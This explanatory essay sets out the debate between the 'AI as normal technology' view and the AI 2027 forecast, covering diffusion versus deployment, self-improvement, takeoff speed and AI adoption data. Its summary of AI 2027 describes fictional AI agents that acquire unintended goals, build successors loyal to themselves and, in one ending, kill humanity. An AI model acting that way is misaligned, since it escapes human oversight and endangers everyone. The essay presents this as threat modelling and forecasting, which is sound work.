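# The "AI as normal technology" case against planning around self-improving AI

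## What is the dispute about, and who is on each side?

"AI as normal technology" is the view, put forward by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that AI will take decades to change society because firms, professions and legislatures absorb any powerful technology slowly. They want most safety work to happen where people put AI to use. Many people in AI safety instead expect AI systems to take over the research that produces better AI systems, perhaps within a few years, and they plan around that event because progress could then outrun anyone's ability to respond. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the decisive period for safety will be a short stretch of automated research inside a handful of companies or a long one in which hospitals, courts, armies and offices work out what to do with the technology.

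### Two publications of April 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position on 15 April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough. They reject a sudden takeoff, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) incoherent. They describe this view as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

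The rival text, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), had come out about two weeks earlier. It describes the near future as a story, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents chosen mainly for their usefulness in AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help, and by January 2027 three times as fast. China steals a model. The agents take over the research, acquire goals their makers did not intend, and start building successors loyal to themselves. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the United States merges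 its leading projects, outside researchers help bring the systems under control, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

Readers often take the title *AI 2027* as a firmer forecast than its writers intended. 2027 was their single most likely date, but their medians were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a statement signed by members of both camps, gives their medians for strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Between the publication of *AI 2027* and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. An uneventful 2027 would therefore count against the scenario's timing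 without settling much about the mechanism behind it.

### The terms

Much of the argument depends on the difference between deployment and diffusion, which people often treat as the same thing. Deployment means making an AI capability available to users, whether the public or a company's own staff. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into real work, along with the changes in habits, organisations and laws that its use requires. OpenAI could deploy its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT's enormous user base almost at once. Yet *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that nearly a year later, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. It also reports that use of the thinking mode rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, so some of the delay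 evidently came from users having to pick the model from a menu.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making further improvements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) of a system that "may be smart enough to develop its own successor". In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain updates its Agent-2 model every day with training data that the previous day's version produced. People still direct that loop, which would become closed-loop if they no longer did.

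Narayanan has complained, with some justification, that the phrase covers too much. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he describes a modest version, in which a language model proposes changes to its design or data, tests them automatically and keeps whatever works. He regards this as little more than an automated search over settings, which computer scientists have had for years. In the ambitious version, AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community, hundreds of thousands of people. A company could truthfully announce the modest version, and many people could think it meant the ambitious one.

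Research uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a laboratory's AI progress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors use a version called the AI R&D progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI assistance. The multiplier covers only progress from better algorithms, which they take to be about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. It also accounts for the time experiments take to run, so waiting days for results lowers the multiplier even if the AI thinks quickly.

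An intelligence explosion is self-improvement strong enough that each gain in capability arrives faster than the last. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In the milestones of *AI 2027*, for example, the AI R&D progress multiplier is 4 when AI surpasses human coders, 25 when it surpasses human AI researchers, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for full superintelligence.

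A large multiplier need not mean unlimited progress. In an example from the scenario's own authors, the cost of training a model of fixed ability has been halving every year when the multiplier suddenly jumps to 100, so the cost then halves every 3.65 days. If ordinary science would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, the faster research hits the same limits after 18 to 37 days, with the cost having halved five to ten times. Whether the loop would keep accelerating or reach such limits is a separate question from whether it starts.

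Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would pass from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In the scenario, this takes about a year. The systems begin 2027 able to do most of a research engineer's job and end it better than every human at every task. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, thinks a pace up to five times faster or slower is plausible, so takeoff could last anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A fast takeoff does not have to be sudden. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, insists that its model contains no jumps and compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

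### Why planning came to centre on automated research

Coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, made self-improving AI look practical. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running an experiment and comparing scores. A computer can often check the results of such work, and even Narayanan thinks AI does much better on tasks of that kind. A company that builds a better coding agent can therefore use it in its own research the same day. In the joint statement, both sides agree that OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly plan to automate their own research. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Clark sees a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement arriving by 2028. Clark's company is among those trying to bring it about, so his estimate is more informative about intentions than about feasibility.

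The worry for safety planners concerns place as well as speed. In *AI 2027* the public already runs months behind the best systems inside the companies, and once AI does the research a few months amount to a very large gap. Safeguards that begin when a product goes on sale would then begin too late. Anyone who accepts this will put effort into particular things:

- **Evaluations.** Researchers test whether AI can do AI research. The *AI 2027* authors treat RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of research and software tasks, as important evidence of how close automation is.
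- **Thresholds.** A company names in advance a level of research ability at which it will tighten its safeguards or stop.
- **Security.** If a model speeds up research by half, a thief who takes it gains nearly that speed. OpenBrain begins with defences typical of a fast-growing technology firm, adequate against low-priority attacks by capable hackers, and has barely started on those it would need against a hostile state.
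- **Government plans.** Officials watch for a secret intelligence explosion and prepare to bring in outside oversight, or even to merge the leading projects.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of what is on this list, and they too want governments to watch for dangerous progress made in secret, but they object to making it the centre of policy. They think drastic measures premised on an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology.

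### The exchange so far

- **April 2025.** *AI 2027* appears, and *AI as Normal Technology* follows on the 15th. The timing was a coincidence; a symposium at the Knight Institute fixed the date of the essay.
- **3 June 2025.** The magazine Prospect, in *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), sets the two side by side.
- **July 2025.** Kapoor and Larsen join a two-day workshop to find near-term predictions on which the camps strongly disagree. To the participants' surprise, they fail.
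- **Summer 2025.** The AI Futures Project replies at length. Its members name as the biggest disagreement their expectation that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years.
- **9 September 2025.** Narayanan and Kapoor publish their guide. They say the reply mostly talks past them, since self-improvement is not the point on which their own case turns.
- **12 November 2025.** Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen issue the joint statement. Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together, wrote the first draft.
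- **May 2026.** Thompson asks whether AI is normal and doubts it where risks are concerned. Kapoor and Narayanan answer him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*
- **July 2026.** Narayanan defends the framework before machine-learning researchers at their ICML conference in Seoul.
- **August 2026.** Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, their list of their own essays, add a report of two case studies under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

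The camps have also argued face to face. Kapoor has debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan has debated Kokotajlo.

### What "normal" does not mean

The title "AI as Normal Technology" has caused a lot of confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI will affect society through the same slow channels as earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people should treat it accordingly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to have effects on that scale. They say in the joint statement that AI could, in the long run, automate most cognitive tasks, much as the industrial revolution led to the automation of most physical ones.

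Narayanan and Kapoor also don't use "normal" to mean predictable. Chatbot companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to feed in some users, surprised most observers, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many had forecast did not happen. They think no one can predict the social effects of even today's AI three to five years out. As evidence, they cite a forecast of the years to 2026 that their opponent Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but its predictions about society went mostly in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. One forecaster is a small sample, and the example only partly helps the normal-technology view, because it also gives a reason to listen to Kokotajlo about capabilities.

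Critics object to the word "normal". In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objects that the phrase suggests smartphones and autocorrect. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion (2026), said that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal, even if it takes decades. They are right about the word, but their objection doesn't affect the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with them, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world.

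A more serious misreading is that the view predicts AI will stop improving. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor told their new readers that they might not have understood it. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they don't treat a model release, weak or strong, as evidence for or against their view. This makes their position hard to test with a benchmark. Their core claim is that a long causal chain runs from capability to social effect, and they themselves call this a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. The contestable part is the advice they draw from it, that people need not worry so much about how fast capabilities develop.

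The scope of that advice has shifted slightly. In the September 2025 guide, they applied it even to a world with self-improving AI, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan was stating the condition prominently, saying the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but the concession brings him closer to the AI Futures Project's account of what the dispute is about.

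### Who holds which view

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes a side in the dispute, writes in *The Three AI Pills* that he expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything within a natural lifetime, and that a large share of employees at the leading AI companies expect it too. He thinks most economists and most people in government take seriously, at best, only what AI can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the sides differently. They say that only people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" could call their view sceptical, and they place their expectations for AI's effect on work toward the aggressive end of the range among economists who study it. Executives in charge of AI strategy in various industries have told them that they had been thinking along the same lines.

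Not everyone fits on one side. The guide makes two largely separate arguments. The economic argument is that better models will not by themselves remove the barriers to diffusion, and the safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. A reader can accept either and reject the other, as Thompson roughly does. He finds that growth, unemployment and wages so far look much as one would expect with an ordinary general-purpose technology, but he still thinks the dangers may justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan dispute that remedy, but they accept that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, which supports his case.

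## Why does this view put the spread of AI ahead of the pace of its development?

Narayanan and Kapoor put the spread of AI first because they think a new AI method changes little until people have built products with it, learned to use them and rearranged their work around them. They present this as a worldview and don't set it out as a formal argument. Still, the reasoning in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* comes down to six steps:

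1. AI helps or harms people only when somebody uses it.
2. A new AI method comes into use, and goes on to change society, through four stages: methods, applications, early adoption and wider adaptation.
3. Each stage has its own speed limits.
4. Most of those limits lie outside the AI system, in people, organisations, laws and the physical world.
5. Better AI therefore does not remove them.
6. So effort belongs mainly at the deployment stage, both to gain the benefits and to contain the harms.

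If the steps hold, faster AI research need not bring faster social change.

### Four stages and their speed limits

They adapted the stages from diffusion-of-innovations theory, a classic account of how new practices spread, with some influence from Jeffrey Ding, who studies how countries compete through technology. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a way of measuring progress and some speed limits:

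| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | The last stretch of work between a model and a finished product; unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
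| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in methods as a ladder of generality. Each higher rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do something new. Machine learning was one rung, because programmers could collect training examples instead of working out the rules for each task. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this progress to continue, and although they mention some limits on the speed of AI research, their case does not depend on these limits.

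Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the ladder does the same for products. The AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods backed by large amounts of computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They accept this for methods but think it has never come close to being true of product development. Their example is the system that chooses what people see on social media. Its machine-learning models have become more general, but engineers still have to write the business rules, the interface and much else by hand, which can take around a million lines of code.

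Better AI can make writing code less of a barrier, and a million lines of code is already a lower barrier than it was in April 2025. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues criticized the claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026). The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing software. But Rabanser and his colleagues accepted that agents can now work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

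### Capability, reliability and test scores

Unreliability is harder to overcome. An AI agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten makes a good demonstration, but few travellers would trust it with their money. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and consider it a major barrier to agents that automate real work.

Their own research group has since tried to measure the gap. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the group tested 15 models on two benchmarks, measuring how predictably, consistently, robustly and safely each model behaved as well as how often it succeeded. In their tests, 24 months of rapid gains in capability had produced only small gains in reliability. Models that had become much more accurate still gave different results from one run to the next, did worse when somebody reworded a request, and often failed to predict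 when they were likely to succeed.

This is good evidence that AI systems can become capable well before they become reliable. It is weaker evidence for the argument as a whole, because engineers could improve reliability through better training or design without any law or organisation having to change first.

Benchmarks may also fail to measure what people take them to measure, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a problem of construct validity. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but they think this is very weak evidence that it could practise law. The exam rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well, and largely leaves out the practical skills that are hard to test on a computer. Within law, a system that sorts requests by legal area is easy to score because each request has a clear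 right answer. Legal filings are much harder to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating them would change the profession far more.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same weakness in forecasts. Participants on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have developers build applications and test them with professionals in realistic conditions. The trials of this kind they knew of in 2025 generally found modest benefits, with AI helping professionals more than replacing them, although some copywriters and translators had already lost their work.

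The point about benchmarks is a reason not to expect social effects just because scores are rising. A bad test doesn't itself slow anything down. It also isn't evidence that AI is unready to practise law, since a flawed legal exam can't settle that question either way.

### Caution where mistakes are costly

For the adoption stage, Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on their work on predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. With colleagues, they compiled a list of about 50 such uses, including predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical models, usually regression, with a few hand-picked variables. More complex models were rare, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. In these fields, practice lagged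 decades behind the available methods.

"AI as Normal Technology" cites safety as a major reason to focus on how AI spreads. The harder a model is to understand, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail on data it wasn't tested on. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the hospital software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the variables Epic trained it on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. So in testing, the tool was partly picking up a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. In real use, it had to warn doctors before they made that diagnosis, when there was no prescription to go on.

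The sepsis example gives a strong reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly, but it is weaker evidence that they do. Andrew Wong and others, whose independent 2021 evaluation Narayanan and Kapoor cite, described the tool in their title as "widely implemented", so hospitals had evidently adopted it before outsiders found out how badly it worked.

The AI Futures Project also objects that these examples are relics of the 2010s, when AI in medicine meant a specialised product that a hospital had to choose, pay for, connect to its records and train its staff to use. A doctor can now ask ChatGPT for a second opinion without any of this. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that a survey of cautious institutions misses them. That is a fair criticism of the list of 50 uses as a guide to how chatbots spread. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to review a treatment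 plan still makes the decision, whereas the systems on the list made or strongly shaped decisions about people's lives. The quick adoption of chatbots for advice therefore does not show that institutions will be quick to let AI make such decisions.

### Rearranging the factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory, which they take from the economic historian Paul A. David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. This was partly because of habit, but also because owners who electrified found that it did not make their factories much more efficient.

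The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory layout around the production line. They also had to reorganise the work. Workers gained more autonomy and flexibility, so firms had to hire and train people differently. Businesses in many industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

Laws and public institutions can take even longer to adapt. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes have become obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI is arriving in workplaces that earlier technology has already sped up, so the tasks it takes over are often not the bottlenecks, while regulation and other outside constraints remain. Law can sometimes help. They credit the American ESIGN Act of 2000, which made electronic signatures legally valid, with helping online commerce grow.

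The factory example is persuasive evidence that a powerful technology can do little good for a long time in a badly arranged workplace. It's less clear that AI will take as long to become useful, because AI might help a factory owner work out a better layout, which an electric motor could not do. The AI Futures Project expects advanced AI to help firms build robots, refit factories and deal with bureaucracy. The project has no historical example of AI doing this on a large scale, but the history of electricity doesn't rule it out either.

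### Learning by doing

Each stage depends on the one before it, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that later stages also hold back earlier ones, because many applications improve only when people use them. Narayanan writes in his slides, "Learning from the internet is over." AI now has to learn by doing, and it can't do much in the world until people let it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example. A company builds a car that can handle easy roads, uses the data from those drives to improve it, and then sends the improved car onto harder roads to collect better data. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in much the same way, by playing against stronger and stronger versions of itself. AlphaZero took a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety. A chess program can play millions of bad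 games without hurting anyone, but a car company can't go from a hundred cars to a hundred thousand until it has good reason to think the cars won't kill people. It has to expand gradually, with each round only somewhat larger than the last.

Self-driving car companies that tried to go faster generally did badly. Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, fell behind, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

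Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops in work that is much less dangerous than driving. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, not written down in a form a model could learn from. An AI system may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm, and firms may not want to share sensitive data with an AI company. New scientific and social knowledge takes even longer to gain, because somebody has to test drugs or economic policies on real people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't allow AI developers to scale up such experiments quickly, and shouldn't.

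### Would AI that learns faster escape the loop?

The AI Futures Project responds by pointing to how quickly teenagers learn to drive. Most can do it after a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so any limit on how quickly something can learn to drive must allow for learning at least that fast. The group suggests that AI takes longer because it is less data-efficient, meaning it needs far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. It sees no reason why AI's data efficiency shouldn't improve, or why it should stop improving at the human level. The group makes the same argument about social knowledge. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a more data-efficient AI could learn more from them.

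This reply to the self-driving example is partly right. Self-driving took two decades with the methods engineers had, and a car that needed a hundredth of the experience would go through the loop far fewer times. The comparison with teenagers slightly overstates how quickly people learn, since a teenager has spent some sixteen years watching things move and people behave before the first lesson. But a large AI model also starts with a great deal of general training, so the teenager's head start doesn't show that AI must always learn slowly.

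Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this reply. They warn that what looks like one missing breakthrough may turn out to be many, because there may be no single algorithm that learns efficiently in every setting. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited range of tasks. In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they add that a model such as OpenAI's o3 did not keep what it learned in use. If one user taught it to work with a new software library, the next user had to teach it again, unless the developer retrained the model. They called learning on the fly an open research problem. None of this shows that the problem is permanent. Both sides are guessing about future research, and the AI Futures Project bases its guess on the human example, not on a measured trend.

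A bigger weakness of the reply is that learning to drive safely is different from showing others that you do. Suppose regulators want to be 95% confident that a car causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If *p* is the fatal-crash rate per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is about *e*^(−*pn*). That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. It would have to drive that far whether it learned to drive from a billion miles or from twenty hours.

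Regulators could look at minor crashes and near misses, which are much more common, instead of insisting on a test like that. They license teenagers after a short exam because they already know roughly how teenagers drive. They could also come to trust a well-understood family of AI systems, but people would still need time to gather the experience that this trust rests on. Similarly, if a drug's effects take five years to appear, a better learner might need fewer patients but would still have to wait for the results.

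Greater data efficiency would weaken the argument most where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly, as in booking travel or answering customers. It would help less where mistakes are rare and deadly, and it can't supply information that nobody has recorded or that firms refuse to share.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

*AGI is not a milestone* mainly argues that no level of capability will bring sudden effects. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match or outperform people at a wide range of tasks. Some prominent commentators had called o3 a kind of AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor asked what would follow if that were true. They concluded that almost nothing would, and that businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently if a company announced it had built AGI.

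Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded because the bomb exploded, and its use had immediate consequences for the war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither such a clear sign of success nor such immediate consequences. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to test for this in a laboratory, because it depends on the rest of the world as well as on the AI. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on patients.

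A definition based on test scores has the opposite fault, since a system could meet it without being much use. Proponents of this view imagine a more competent successor to o3 that plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess program but still fails badly at many real jobs.

This view rests on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people set it. Power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people connect it to and permit it to do. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor worry little about which country gets to AGI first. They say a lead of a few months matters little if the benefits take decades to spread.

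"AI as Normal Technology" is convincing about the economy as a whole. Industries differ so much that it's hard to imagine one model release automating most of them at once. But the lack of a clear threshold doesn't mean the effects will be gradual. A flood can rise very quickly even though there is no exact depth at which it becomes serious.

In this essay Narayanan and Kapoor already made the exception for recursive self-improvement that Narayanan stressed in 2026. They wrote that self-improvement might produce "some discontinuities in impact" even if wide diffusion stayed slow, and they recommended early warning systems for it. Such a system must trigger at some level of capability, so they accept that a development inside a laboratory could be worth acting on before its effects have spread.

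### Which steps carry the weight?

The argument's first steps are nearly tautological. It is hard to deny that AI affects people only when somebody uses it, if "use" includes use by the developer's own staff or by a thief who has stolen the model. But on that broad reading, the important use could happen before a product goes on sale. The division into four stages is a classification, and hardly anyone thinks that every stage takes no time. Still, some delays have nearly disappeared because developers can now deploy a new capability at once, although Narayanan and Kapoor think this has sped up diffusion only slightly.

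The argument depends much more on the claim that the limits lie outside AI systems and that better AI won't remove them. Of the examples given, factory layouts, liability law and the privacy of a firm's records are clearly outside the AI, but unreliability and slow learning are faults in the AI itself. Even a limit outside the AI can ease when the AI improves. A safety regulator's decision about a self-driving car, for example, depends a good deal on how well the car drives. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example themselves when they say that language models have made it relatively trivial to develop a translation app.

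Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also partly a recommendation. In the guide they write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge of treatment could stop doing so, perhaps because a competitor has. If enough organisations gave up such limits, AI would spread faster than they predict, even though their advice to keep the limits might still be good. They reply that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can add to the pressure to control it. The fate of Cruise and Uber fits this, but Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI, where rivalry could push much harder against caution. The AI Futures Project counts the military, governments and the AI companies as the three adopters that matter most in its scenario.

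The slow spread of AI is a sound reason to focus on adoption when the concern is jobs and economic growth. If workplaces take decades to reorganise, governments have time to respond, and they can do more good by helping with the reorganisation than by speeding up the next model. The limits on how fast AI spreads give much less reassurance about misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, attackers can skip most of them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they base their case about misuse on whether a given capability helps defenders more than it helps attackers, and on whether society builds its defences in time.

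## How fast is AI actually spreading through work and institutions?

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Both camps cite these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize the small share of hours, along with an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The gain would be that size if people produced about 25% more in an hour of work with AI than in an hour without it. The AI Futures Project replies that the share of hours will rise quickly.

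The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer. It reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the PC reached 20% within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each. The price difference explains why AI spread faster, but doesn't change the fact that it did. The objection about hours is stronger, since people who had paid for a PC presumably meant to use it, while people can try a chatbot without planning to keep using it.

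The camps disagree in much the same way about how much doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and one of its members, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, thinks that sounds right. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* instead cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that count included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

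"Clinical decision-making" could cover anything from looking up a dose to deciding on a diagnosis, while the 12% refers to one specific use. Neither figure measures how often doctors consulted a chatbot or whether it changed anyone's treatment, so neither helps much in judging how far medicine depends on AI.

### Deployment is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think people who call AI adoption rapid are usually thinking of deployment. They would measure diffusion by how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They are especially annoyed by a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix did. Social networks start slowly because they are of little use until other people join. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. Two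 months is also too short for anyone to change how they work. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. Doubling in a year is still fast, but much slower than extending the chart's line would suggest.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI feels as if it is arriving faster than earlier technologies did, and they attribute this to how it is released. People who went online in the 1990s often had to wait for PCs to become affordable, and in the meantime they got some experience at work or at a friend's house. AI companies now release each new capability to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they usually decide not to.

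The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive adopters determine the pace. It cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that several news outlets suspected the White House of using a chatbot to work out its April 2025 tariffs, because four popular models recommended the same odd formula. The government denied it. If the suspicion was right, one chatbot session affected trade with most of the world but would barely have shown up in a survey of work hours.

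An aggressive adopter can determine how fast others adopt AI if rivals have to copy it, or if it has power over everyone else, as a government does. But a doctor who hands decisions to a chatbot risks a malpractice suit, and other doctors don't have to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most tasks are mundane even in risky professions, so a high rate of use among lawyers doesn't necessarily mean that they leave important decisions to AI.

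### What firms report

The US Census Bureau runs the most useful regular survey of American firms. Software developer Simon Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the Bureau questions 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. The Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, reports that the share saying yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

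That question missed firms that used AI only for marketing or accounting. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in "any business function", and the share was 17.3%. Joining the two series shows adoption rising by seven points in two months, but most of that rise came from the new wording.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, on the new question, between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% did. In Willison's chart, which averages the latest six surveys, the share as of the 22 October 2026 release was 40.7% for these large firms and 23.8% for firms with 20 to 49 employees.

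*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI. Most firms are small, so this figure understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. When firms are weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%. That includes people who don't use AI themselves but whose employer uses it for something.

The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. A Federal Reserve note (2026) shows that about 9% expected to at the start of 2025, and about that share were using it by the end of June. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% expected to be using it within six months, and by early May, with a little of that period left, at most 20% were. These figures show no sign that AI has spread through firms faster than they planned.

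Other surveys find many more users, though still little effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years. They would probably have noticed a large gain in productivity, though they could easily have overlooked a small one.

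In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, but only 18% of the users said they had fully integrated it into their core operations. The much lower Census figures suggest that owners who join such a programme are unusually keen on new methods. Their use has become more serious, though, as the share of users who relied on AI for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42%.

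### A company that set out to double its output

Programmers took up AI early and use it heavily, and they need no regulator's permission to do so. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 129,134 projects on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, estimated that 16–23% had adopted coding agents within months of the agents' appearance.

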